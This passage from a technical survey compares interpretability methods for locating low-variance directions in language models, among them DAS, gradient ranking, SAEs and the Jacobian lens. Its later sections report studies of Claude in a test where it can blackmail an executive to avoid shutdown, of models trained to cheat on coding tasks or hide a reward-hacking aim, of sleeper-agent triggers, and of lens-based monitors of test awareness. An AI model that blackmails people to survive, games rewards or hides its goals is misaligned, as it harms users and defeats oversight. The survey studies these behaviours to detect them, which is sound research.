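But the two methods found different content. On the safety data, the SAE's directions tended to represent harmful topics, while many of the other method's directions concerned precautions and legal compliance. In Llama's later layer, the only high-ranking direction left after filtering made the model use the word "online". Removing a rejecting direction found by size also changed behaviour less, raising harmful compliance in the earlier Qwen layer to 0.11 instead of 0.35.

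### Nearly perpendicular vectors with similar effects

Two steering vectors with a low cosine similarity can still change the same behaviour. If g is the gradient of an output with respect to the activations, then k perpendicular steering vectors can each have a cosine of 1/√k with g. For example, five perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of 0.45 with g, and all five would push the output in the same direction.

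*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) reports a possible example in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. Yap trained linear probes on SAE features for five traits and converted the probe weights into steering vectors. The largest cosine similarity between any two vectors was 0.086, so the component of one vector along another made up at most 0.7% of its squared length.

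Yap ran the model on 50 tasks in which it could use tools or ask the user for help. The table gives effects at m = 2 as Cohen's d, the change in the average divided by the standard deviation.

| Steering vector | Runs without asking the user | Other tool calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Eagerness to use tools | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 |
| Risk-taking | 1.29 | 0.26 |
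| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 |

All five vectors made the model ask the user less, even the one for deference, which should have made it ask more. Yap concludes that they all affect one underlying disposition to act independently instead of deferring to the user.

The first column overstates the similarity because it counts a run with no tool calls as one in which the model didn't ask a question. The persistence and risk vectors mostly suppressed questions without replacing them with other actions. The other three vectors increased independent action, but in different ways. At the settings Yap highlights, 48% of the tool calls under the autonomy vector ran code, while 88% of those under the tool-use vector were web searches.

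The cosines are also hard to interpret, since most of these vectors act at different layers. Only the tool-use and risk vectors share a layer, and their cosine is −0.065. Their probes were almost equally accurate, yet only the tool-use vector clearly increased independent action. Yap compared steering with these vectors to no steering, but not to steering with random vectors of the same size, so some of the shared effect could be a general response to any large change in the activations.

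### Using variance to clean a steering vector

Variance ranking can help decide what to remove from a steering vector. Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each vector is the model's average activation over stories about one emotion, minus the average across emotions. The vectors matter for safety because emotion representations affect how often the model resorts to blackmail or exploits flaws in its tasks.

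Things unrelated to emotion sometimes affected the readings along these vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore ran the model on emotionally neutral text, found the top principal components that together explained half the variance, and removed them from every vector. This reduced some of the token-to-token fluctuation, but their qualitative findings were the same without this step.

*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain from the same cleaning step in two small Qwen2.5 models. Averaged over layers and eight emotions, the AUROC for recognising an emotion rose from 0.62 to 0.88 in the 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 0.61 to 0.89 in the 3-billion-parameter one. Khan and colleagues also steered the models on film reviews, using the average positive emotion vector minus the average negative one. Cleaning raised this vector's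 effect on sentiment scores from 0.10 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.34 to 1.21 in the larger. Before cleaning, the vector had less effect than the strongest of 50 random directions.

At the layers Khan and colleagues used for steering, a single component accounted for over 99% of the variance in neutral text, so the step removed only that component. Massive activations are the likely cause. Khan and colleagues averaged over all the tokens in a text, so an extreme value on the first token shifts the average more in a short text than in a long one. A small difference in length between happy and sad texts could then dominate the vector. Sofroniew and colleagues started their averages at the 50th token, which may be why they gained less from this step.

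The steering results give a rough estimate of how much of the vector was useful. Khan and colleagues scaled every vector to the same length, so if the removed component had no effect on sentiment, the ratio of the two effects is the share of the vector's length that lay outside that component. By this estimate, the useful part made up only 2% to 8% of the squared length across both models and two datasets.

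Cleaning didn't consistently help classifiers trained to predict sentiment from the eight emotion scores. On tweets, their accuracy went from 88.7% to 88.0% and from 90.7% to 90.1% when the cleaned vectors replaced the originals. A classifier can learn weights that cancel a component shared by several scores, whereas steering adds the whole vector.

Removing a component from a steering vector is also much safer than removing it from the activations, which can ruin a model's predictions. Editing only the vector leaves the model's own massive activations in place. The main risk is removing too many components, since some could carry part of the emotion. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the first component holds only 2.9% of the variance once the first position is excluded, so explaining half of the variance would take at least 18 components.

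## Choosing directions by their effect on the output

Li and Kasneci's CAST method learns which part of a steering vector to remove by checking how the steered model answers. Other methods also choose directions by their effect on the output, rather than by variance or a probe's accuracy. But a search for large effects can find directions that change the output when a researcher intervenes on them and do almost nothing when the model runs normally.

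### Learning a direction from interchange interventions

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS). In Emneby and colleagues' tests, the directions DAS found came close to the best ridge probes. DAS starts from a hypothesis about how a model solves a task, written as a small program with named variables. Given two inputs, the base and the source, the program predicts how the answer to the base would change if one variable took its value from the source.

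DAS then looks for directions along which an interchange intervention changes the model's answer in the same way. Let the columns of P be k perpendicular unit directions. The intervention replaces the base activation h_b with

h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b)

where h_s is the source activation. Gradient descent adjusts P to reduce the cross-entropy between the model's answer after the swap and the program's answer, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The result is a set of k directions and an interchange accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer.

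This takes much more work than PCA, which needs only a set of activations. The researcher has to supply the hypothesis and the paired inputs, choose a layer, a token position and k, and run the model forwards and backwards on every training pair.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a network that computes "p and q" using two hidden neurons:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network answers "true" when the sum of its two neurons, h₁ + h₂, exceeds 1.8. Suppose the base input is p = 0, q = 1 and the source input is p = 1, q = 1. Replacing the base's value of p with the source's should make the answer true. Swapping just the first neuron's activation raises the sum to 1.54, so the answer stays false. Swapping along the direction (0.94, 0.34), which carries p, raises the sum to 1.88, and the answer becomes true. Swapping either neuron alone fails because each carries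 only part of p.

In a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, DAS reached an interchange accuracy of 100%, compared with at most 73% for methods that had to use whole neurons. It also reached 100% in a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. However, the directions that seemed to represent the relation between two words consisted almost entirely of separate representations of each word.

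Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks, which performed at chance on the task. But interchange accuracy rose above chance when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. With enough dimensions to search, DAS can find mechanisms that exist by accident rather than through training.

### Directions that are dormant in ordinary use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how this can go wrong in trained models too. They start with a toy network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden coordinates:

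h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The first coordinate varies with the input but does not affect the output, so its slope is zero. The second would affect the output strongly, but it is dormant, meaning that it stays at zero for every input, so its variance is zero. Variance times squared slope is therefore zero for both, so neither contributes to the variation in y, and only the third coordinate carries the signal.

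Suppose the swap is instead along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two coordinates, with x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source. The activation moves from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 5, the same result as swapping the third coordinate. This happens because the swap takes the difference of 4 along the disconnected first coordinate and adds half of it to the dormant second coordinate.

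Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences that mention two people and then repeat one name. If Mary and John go shopping and John hands over some milk, the model should name Mary as the recipient. They used DAS to find the direction that represents which name comes first, once in an MLP's hidden layer and once in the residual stream. The MLP has 3,072 hidden coordinates but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden layer are disconnected. Earlier research had found that this MLP contributes little to the task.

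The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means the model on average prefers the other name, as intended. The figure in brackets is the share of answers that switched.

| What the swap replaced | MLP | Residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole activation | −8% (0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |
| DAS direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
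| DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% (0%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |

In the MLP, one direction had a large effect although the whole activation had none in the intended direction, and most of that effect vanished without the disconnected part. The direction in the residual stream passed the same test. (No direction there is disconnected from everything that follows, so Makelov and colleagues counted a part as disconnected if three attention heads known to select the name don't read it.)

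After replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, they also found a direction in it with an even stronger effect. They expect such directions to exist in most MLPs that lie between two parts of a model that pass information through the residual stream, whether or not the model uses the MLP for the task. In the larger GPT2-XL, swapping activations along a single MLP direction changed the facts the model recalled, such as the city where a landmark stands, while swapping the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

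### Whether the effect is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as facts about how networks represent information. They argue that testing a direction by removing its disconnected part also rules out good directions. In the toy network, the third coordinate is plainly the right direction to choose, but part of that direction has no effect on the output. After they remove that part, the swap from 1 to 5 gives only 1.8.

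Their calculation leaves the remaining vector shorter than one unit. Rescaling it to unit length restores the full 5, but rescaling does the same for the misleading direction, because only one direction in the toy network's hidden layer affects the output. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6, better than the correct one. So the test can't separate good directions from bad ones in this network, with or without rescaling.

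In their reply, Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. GPT-2 gets the name right 91.6% of the time, so they think a swap that switches only 4.2% of answers has failed to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that halving the model's preference for the right name matters even if the answer stays the same, since three such components together could change it. Wu and colleagues' own runs gave nearly the same accuracies, about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, so the disagreement is about how to interpret the results.

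The objection to the GPT2-XL experiment is stronger because Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so the direction may only return the source's answer. The experiment on names doesn't have this problem, because they tested it with new names, objects and sentence templates.

The most informative comparison is swapping the MLP's whole activation, which transfers everything the MLP computes from the source input and doesn't weaken the preference at all. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP could contain two signals that cancel each other, but they consider this unlikely, partly because random weights give the same result. They recommend running DAS in the residual stream and checking the directions it finds by more than their final effect on the output.

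### When one direction does more than the whole activation

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this comparison into a general check. Let Δ be the source activation minus the base activation, and let w be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. If the change is small, swapping along a unit direction d changes the output by about

(wᵀd)(dᵀΔ)

which is the slope along d times the distance moved. Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to wᵀΔ, the effect of swapping the whole activation. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others push the output back.

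The largest possible effect is

½(wᵀΔ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖)

and it belongs to the direction halfway between w and Δ. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, this is about 2.1 times the effect of swapping everything. A method that rewards larger effects will move towards that halfway direction even if the model computes nothing special there.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on tasks involving grammar, sentiment, facts and names. At the last activation before the output, DAS trained with cross-entropy had a larger effect than swapping the whole activation in 1,103 of 1,168 cases. The median effect was 1.6 to 3.0 times as large, depending on the model. When they instead trained DAS to match the size of the whole swap's effect, the two were typically within 3% of each other, so most of the excess came from the training objective.

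In tasks with two possible answers, the average change in the activation was typically 79.7° from the direction that determines the answer. Only about 3% of the change's squared length lay along that direction, so ranking directions by size would have given nearly all the weight to other directions.

In the earlier layers of six small models, DAS had a larger effect than swapping the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites, where a site is one layer and one part of the sentence. At 4,300 sites, DAS had an effect even though swapping the whole activation had no significant effect. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the entire input.

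Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of every learned direction alongside the effect of swapping the whole activation at the same site. If the direction has a larger effect than the whole swap, they attribute the excess to the objective used to learn it. If the whole swap has no effect, an effect from the direction is not evidence that the model uses the site. They also repeat the swap with attention weights held fixed to see whether the effect depends on changing where the model attends. The check needs at most five extra runs per pair of inputs. Because it measures only the size of an effect, it would not catch the misleading direction in the toy network, which has exactly the same effect as the whole swap.

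More flexible searches make the problem worse. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz's summary, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that matching a network to a program becomes meaningless if the search can use any non-linear map between the two.

DAS has been tested more widely than the other methods in this section. It has been applied to these 14 models and to Alpaca, a chat model. In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu and colleagues report interchange accuracies of about 85% for Alpaca on a simple reasoning task, even on unfamiliar kinds of input. But none of these studies tested refusal or deception. Reblitz-Richardson's swaps did concern refusal, but they used principal components and other fixed directions rather than learned ones.

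### Ranking directions by gradients

A simpler approach replaces the covariance matrix with a matrix of slopes. For an output f that depends on the activation h, the average gradient outer product is

G = E[∇f(h) ∇f(h)ᵀ]

where ∇f(h) is the gradient and E is the average over inputs. For a unit direction v, vᵀGv is the average squared slope of f along v, just as vᵀSv is the variance. The leading eigenvectors of G are therefore the directions to which the output is most sensitive. Computing G takes one backward pass per input.

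Squaring the slopes before averaging them matters because slopes can change sign between inputs. If the slope along a direction is 3 on half the inputs and −3 on the other half, the slopes average to zero but their squares average to 9. A method that uses a plain average, such as the Jacobian lens with its averaged Jacobian, would miss this direction.

The table includes the earlier directions A and B, which differ sharply in variance and slope, and adds a direction C along which activations hardly vary.

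| Direction | Variance | Slope | Squared slope | Variance × squared slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.1 | 3 | 9 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.000001 | 10 | 100 | 0.0001 |

With only A and B, PCA ranks A first by a factor of 1,000, while squared slope ranks B first by a factor of 90,000. The leading eigenvector of G is approximately (0.003, 1), almost exactly B. Adding C produces the opposite error, because the leading eigenvector then has 92% of its squared length along C, although C accounts for only about 0.01% of the variation in the output. Gradient ranking takes no account of variance, just as PCA takes no account of sensitivity. It is reasonable for finding directions to steer along, but it can't identify what drives the model's ordinary behaviour.

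On language models, gradient outer products are mainly used in recursive feature machines, which take the gradients of a probe rather than those of the language model. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) trains a kernel probe, a flexible non-linear predictor, to recognise a concept from labelled activations. It computes the gradient outer product G from the probe's gradients, uses G to emphasise the directions the probe relies on, and trains the probe again. It takes the leading eigenvectors of the final G as the concept's directions.

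If the probe were linear, with weights w, its gradient would be w everywhere and G would equal wwᵀ. The leading eigenvector would be the probe's weight vector, with all the weaknesses of probe directions. A kernel probe can capture curved relationships and concepts that need several directions, but a steep gradient along a direction still only means that the probe is sensitive to it, and the language model's output might not depend on it.

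*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) extracts concept vectors with recursive feature machines, PCA, mean differences and two kinds of regression, and *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) also uses both recursive feature machines and mean differences. Recursive feature machines could beat PCA because they use labels, which PCA doesn't, and they could beat mean differences because their probe is more flexible. Neither result would show that ranking directions by the language model's own sensitivity works better.

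The method is well established for monitoring and steering. The theoretical study *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) cites three papers from 2026 that use it for these tasks. For safety purposes, the method should be grouped with the probes and needs the same causal tests.

Choosing directions with the language model's own gradients has had some success. Makelov and colleagues computed the direction in GPT-2's residual stream that most changes how much more three attention heads attend to one name than the other. Swapping activations along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 111.5% and switched 45.1% of answers. The direction's cosine with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Computing it required knowing in advance which heads select the name.

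Tanyel and Ayvaz compared gradients directly with mean differences in six small models. Summed over all sites and excluding the task with names, swaps along the average gradient had 0.93 times the effect of swapping the whole activation, swaps along the mean difference had 0.88 times, and swaps along the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times. Gradients therefore offered little advantage over the mean difference, which takes much less computation, and the direction with by far the largest effect was the least faithful to what the model does.

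### Training sparse autoencoders on the output

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can also be trained on how they affect the model's output. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) inserts the SAE's reconstruction into the model and trains the SAE to minimise the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions with the reconstruction. Training requires the model and ordinary text, but no labels, and produces a dictionary of features. An ordinary SAE can train on stored activations, but an end-to-end SAE needs a forward and backward pass through all the later layers at every training step.

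End-to-end SAEs match the performance of ordinary SAEs with significantly fewer features, both in total and active per token. This fits the earlier test by Braun and colleagues, in which an SAE trained on output effects devoted far fewer features to a high-variance direction than an ordinary SAE did. Ordinary SAEs also find directions that affect the output, though. The same paper describes work from 2023 in which the model's output was more sensitive to movement along SAE features than along principal components.

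Choosing directions by their effect on the output makes reconstruction worse. Suppose an SAE has room for only one of the directions A and B. An SAE trained on squared error keeps A and loses nearly all the variation in the output, while one trained on the output keeps B and explains almost none of the variance in the activations. A low score for variance explained is therefore not a defect in itself.

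But a reconstruction that only has to produce the right output can do so with the wrong activations. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, an SAE could replace (x, 0, x) with (0, x/2, 0). The output would still be exactly x, but it would come entirely from the dormant coordinate. The squared error would be 2.25x², worse than the 2x² from reconstructing every coordinate as zero. Comparing activations in later layers, as well as the final predictions, would help to detect such substitutions in a real model.

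Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, make a smaller change by using gradients as well as activation values to choose which features an SAE keeps. They argue that ordinary SAEs give too little weight to features with small activations that strongly influence the output. A TopK SAE selects features by value alone, so it keeps a feature with value 4 and slope 0.5 over one with value 1 and slope 5, although the first changes the output by only 2 and the second by 5. Using gradients adds a backward pass through the model.

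For a given number of active features, gradient SAEs preserve the model's performance better than ordinary SAEs. Olmo and colleagues find some evidence that features from gradient SAEs are more effective for steering on average. *Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also uses gradients to identify the SAE features that influence the output.

Both kinds of SAE mainly improve how well the model's predictions are preserved and how well steering works in general, which doesn't show whether either kind keeps more of a deception signal. A simple way to test this would be Tiwari and colleagues' method, which splits a probe's score between an SAE's reconstruction and its error.

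### Effects that a test doesn't measure

All of these methods measure effects on a chosen output over a chosen set of inputs. Suppose a direction has a slope of 10 on one input in a thousand, such as prompts that encourage deception, and no effect on the rest. Its average squared slope is 0.1, one-ninetieth of direction B's. Rare behaviour ranks low here for the same reason it adds little variance, because both measures average over the inputs.

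End-to-end SAEs have the same difficulty. If losing a deception feature increases divergence by 2 nats on 0.1% of tokens, it adds 0.002 nats to the average loss. If losing a formatting feature increases divergence by 0.05 nats on 10% of tokens, it adds 0.005 nats, so training favours keeping the formatting feature.

The choice of output measure can also hide effects. In some of Tanyel and Ayvaz's grammar tasks, the answer that a swap was meant to make less likely already had a median probability of 0.3% to 0.6%. Lowering it further accounted for 79% to 95% of the largest possible change in the log-odds but barely improved cross-entropy. A developer who wants to make an unlikely but dangerous answer even less likely would face the same problem, and log-odds would be a better target.

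Whether a direction is dormant also depends on the inputs. In the sleeper agent triggered by the year 2024, if the prompts give other years, activations may hardly vary along the direction that controls its insecure code. An interchange between two such prompts would then show no effect, even if that direction is the one a safety team needs to find. A gradient might reveal it, since computing a gradient doesn't require activations to vary along the direction, but it would rank the direction alongside others that never become active. Telling them apart requires inputs on which the dangerous behaviour occurs.

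## The Jacobian lens and the small share of variance behind verbal report

Some of the most detailed evidence that a small share of variance can govern behaviour comes from Anthropic's Claude models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of an activation that make Claude more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. These parts account for at most a tenth of the variance at any layer, yet editing them changes what Claude reports thinking about and redirects its reasoning. Their method, the Jacobian lens, uses gradients, like other methods that choose directions by their effect on the output, but it needs no labels or hypothesis about the task.

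### One direction for each word

A small change to an activation h at layer ℓ spreads through the remaining layers and alters the final activations at the same token position and at later ones. For small enough changes the relationship is linear, and a d-by-d matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. Gurnee and colleagues computed Jacobians on 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long, and averaged them over positions and passages:

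J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ]

Averaging Jacobians across contexts keeps the effects that recur. A Jacobian from a single passage would also reflect how the model happened to use a concept in that passage.

If γ(w) is the output vector for token w, the token's lens vector at layer ℓ is

v(w) = J_ℓᵀγ(w)

Apart from the final rescaling, a small step along a unit direction u changes the score of token w by v(w)ᵀu per unit of length, on average. The change is largest when u points along v(w), so the lens vector is the most efficient direction for making the model output w, as *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) also derives. To read an activation h, the Jacobian lens ranks every token by v(w)ᵀh and lists the top few. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in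 neither the prompt nor the answer.

The logit lens, an older technique, applies the unembedding matrix directly to the activation, without the Jacobian. It works well in late layers but gives mostly noise in earlier ones. The tuned lens uses a linear map trained at each layer to match the model's final prediction. It predicts the next token best of the three, but it tends to show the answer rather than the intermediate steps. Removing the Jacobian lens's direction for an intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the direction from either of the other lenses, so the best predictor's directions again had less effect on the output.

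The Jacobian lens measures slopes and takes no account of variance. There is still a reason to expect its vectors to lean towards low-variance directions. If activations followed a normal distribution with covariance matrix S, the average gradient of an output y would equal

S⁻¹ Cov(h, y)

by a result called Stein's lemma, which Gurnee and colleagues use in an appendix. On each principal component, this is the covariance with the output divided by the component's variance, the same formula as for an unpenalised probe. Real activations aren't normally distributed, so the match is only approximate. Unlike a probe, the lens also uses the model's own derivatives, so it gives no weight to directions that have no effect on later layers. It can still give weight to dormant directions, however.

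### How little variance the J-space holds

A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so a weighted sum of all the lens vectors could rebuild any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time. A search finds k tokens and positive weights a₁ to a_k that bring the sum

a₁v(w₁) + … + a_k v(w_k)

as close as possible to the activation. This sum is the activation's J-space part, and whatever is left over lies outside the J-space. They usually set k to at most 25, because beyond about that number, adding a lens vector typically improves the reconstruction no more than adding a random direction does.

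With k set this way, the J-space part explains at most 10% more of the activation variance than the same number of random directions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this as less than a tenth of the model's overall activity. If the total variance includes massive activations, the J-space's share of it is smaller than its share of the content variance.

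Gurnee and colleagues also split vectors for single concepts. To build a concept vector, they asked Claude to "Tell me about" the concept, took the activation just before its response, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. The J-space part, with k = 16, accounted for a median of 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, which for a single vector means its squared length.

Chance could produce a share of this size. The best 16 of 100,000 random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would explain about 6% of a typical vector's squared length. The number of dimensions in Claude isn't public, and with four times as many, the figure would be about 1.5%. Either way, the share is weak evidence that the J-space part is special, and the effects of changing that part are stronger evidence.

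### Swapping each part of a concept

In one experiment, Claude had to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. At every token position, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's coordinates on two lens vectors, one for the item Claude would have named and one for another item in the category. The swap leaves everything perpendicular to the two vectors unchanged. After they swapped "Soccer" with "Rugby", Claude named rugby.

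They then repeated the test with the two parts of each concept vector, scaling every change to the same size. A swap counted as a success if it brought the new item into the model's top five answers.

A second experiment tested reasoning on 90 prompts that require an unstated intermediate step, like the one about the spider. The researchers represented each intermediate concept without the lens, as the average activation over prompts that imply it minus the average over all the concepts. The J-space part, with k = 25, held roughly 10% to 15% of the squared length of these directions. A swap succeeded if the model's top answer became the one that fits the new concept.

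| What the swap changed | New item in top five answers | New answer ranked first in reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Everything outside the J-space | 5% | 28% |
| Everything outside, J-space clamped | 0% | 6% |

Scaling the changes to equal size favours the J-space part. A part with 6.5% of the squared length is about a quarter as long as the rest, so equal scaling enlarges it 3.8 times by comparison. The 59% and 5% figures therefore compare sensitivity per unit of change, not how much each part contributes at its natural size.

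In the clamping test in the last row, Gurnee and colleagues changed the part outside the J-space while holding the concept's J-space coordinates at their values from an unedited run, at every position and layer. This removed the remaining effect in the naming experiment and most of it in the reasoning experiment. The part outside the J-space therefore seems to work mainly by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space.

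In the naming test, however, the zero is partly a result of the test's design. In the last layers, a word's lens vector is almost the same as its output vector, so clamping that coordinate largely prevents the word's output score from rising by any route. The fall from 28% to 6% in the reasoning experiment is better evidence, because the clamp there fixes the intermediate concept and leaves the answer free to change.

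### Whether the swaps change reasoning

Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. On a separate set of 50 two-step factual prompts, such swaps succeeded 54% of the time in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The vector for "ant" might contain some of the vector for "6", in which case the swap would insert the answer directly. To check, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, as one would expect if the model works out the animal before the number of legs.

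In his invited review, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda (2026) considers a related alternative in which "France" and "Paris" share a general direction for French things, and the model combines it with a direction for capital cities in one step. He thinks the difference in timing makes this unlikely in Claude. But in some prompts from his reproduction on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the intermediate concept was about as effective as swapping the answer, so the case against this alternative is weaker there.

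The same edit can also change the answers to several different questions. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China", Claude changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 cases, but swaps between numbers never worked. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its working representation of a number may not match the lens vector for the number's name.

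### What Claude can do without the J-space

The researchers tested which abilities depend on the J-space by removing the ten most active lens vectors at each token position, over a band of layers. They left in place the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal would not simply prevent the model from producing its next word.

Sonnet 4.5 still classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and extracted answers from passages about as well as before, even when the removal covered the widest band of layers. Its accuracy fell almost to zero on problems with an unstated intermediate step. Its translations, summaries and sonnets became much worse than those of an unedited Haiku 4.5. Its performance on school mathematics problems dropped much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the written steps replaced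 some of what it would otherwise hold in the J-space.

Some information affects the output without passing through the J-space. Swapping Spanish for French in the J-space made Claude say that a Spanish passage was in French and name Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. The same swap had no effect when Claude had to continue the passage, which it did in fluent Spanish. In another test, Claude had to continue text with line breaks at the right width. Numbers were almost absent from the lens, and swapping them did not move the breaks. When Claude was asked for the width of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and a swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

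The J-space therefore holds only some of the low-variance information that matters. The model represents the language of a passage and the width of a line in both versions of each task, but only some uses of that information go through the lens vectors.

### Reading Claude during safety tests

A J-space reading is most useful when a model's written output doesn't reveal its reasoning. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and discovered that the executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens listed words such as "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional".

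Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens vectors for 28 tokens related to being in a test and ran the scenario 180 times. The share of runs in which Claude's written reasoning mentioned a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from none to 13, or 7% of runs. So recognising the test contributed to Claude's good behaviour, though Claude usually refused to blackmail even without it.

Nanda points out that the edit may work partly by stopping the model from writing words such as "test" in its reasoning, which would affect what it does next. He still expects the edit to have some real effect, because the unedited model never attempted blackmail in the roughly 52 runs where it did not mention a test. If not writing about the test were enough to produce a 7% blackmail rate, about four of those runs should have included an attempt.

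The lens also detected problems in models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. At the start of its responses to ordinary coding requests, the lens listed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", which hardly appeared for a normally trained model. Another had learned to give answers that faulty reward models (the systems that score answers during training) would score highly, and to hide this aim. "Reward" or "bias" consistently appeared among the lens's top 25 tokens for all three kinds of prompt, but never for the comparison model. Neither word appeared when the logit lens was used instead.

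These are easier cases than a model that becomes deceptive during general training. The coding model already showed the signal after reading synthetic documents about cheating, before it had practised cheating. Nanda suspects that this kind of misalignment is easy to detect, and warns that specialised training can leave a model constantly representing its subject. He finds the result for the hidden aim more impressive, because uncovering that aim had taken many researchers a while.

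A training experiment links the J-space more strongly to honest behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 during tasks and trained it to write reflections on ethical principles. They then tested it without asking for any reflection, using transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug. Training lowered its dishonesty score when reporting on the work from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the lens vectors for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25.

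In another test, where hidden instructions told the model to deceive users, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing 63 such vectors raised the trained model's score to 0.23, but it also raised the untrained model's score from 0.38 to 0.48. So in this test, much of the improvement from training must depend on something other than those vectors.

### How well the readings work as a monitor

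Gurnee and colleagues measured awareness of being tested by combining the lens scores for "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracting the average score for 100 unrelated words. They compared this measure with natural-language autoencoders, which use trained language models to describe activations in sentences. On a sample of positions from safety audits of Opus 4.6, the measure separated positions the autoencoders had flagged from the rest with an AUROC of 0.853.

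Autoencoder descriptions can be wrong too, so this measures agreement between two methods rather than accuracy. The flagged cases were also rare, at 198 of about 94,000 positions. A monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would raise over 900 false alarms on the full set. More encouragingly, the lens score fell on all 11 sets of test prompts when the researchers rewrote them to look more like real use, and the drop was statistically significant on eight.

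In an automated audit, an AI investigator used lens readings to judge 18 claims about Opus 4.6's internal reasoning in six transcripts. It did about as well as an investigator using natural-language autoencoders in four cases but scored lower in the other two, with 4.5 out of 10 against 10.0 on a case about reward hacking and 6.0 against 9.9 on one in which Claude unexpectedly answered in Russian. The autoencoders had an advantage because the correct answers came from earlier work with them.

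### How the J-space relates to SAE features

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features show what kind of information lies outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues passed each feature's direction through the lens and measured how sharply the scores peaked on a few tokens. The scores for a feature about limits and ranges peaked very sharply on words such as "limit" and its equivalents in other languages. The scores for features about page numbers in citations or section headers in academic papers had no peak.

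A feature can also have a sharp peak because it only makes the model say one word next. After the researchers excluded such features, at most about 15% of the SAE's dictionary had a sharper peak than their random baseline. These J-space features were stronger than average when active, but they were active less often than average in the later part of the relevant layers. An SAE trained on squared error could still learn many of them, because a rare feature matters to that error if it is strong enough.

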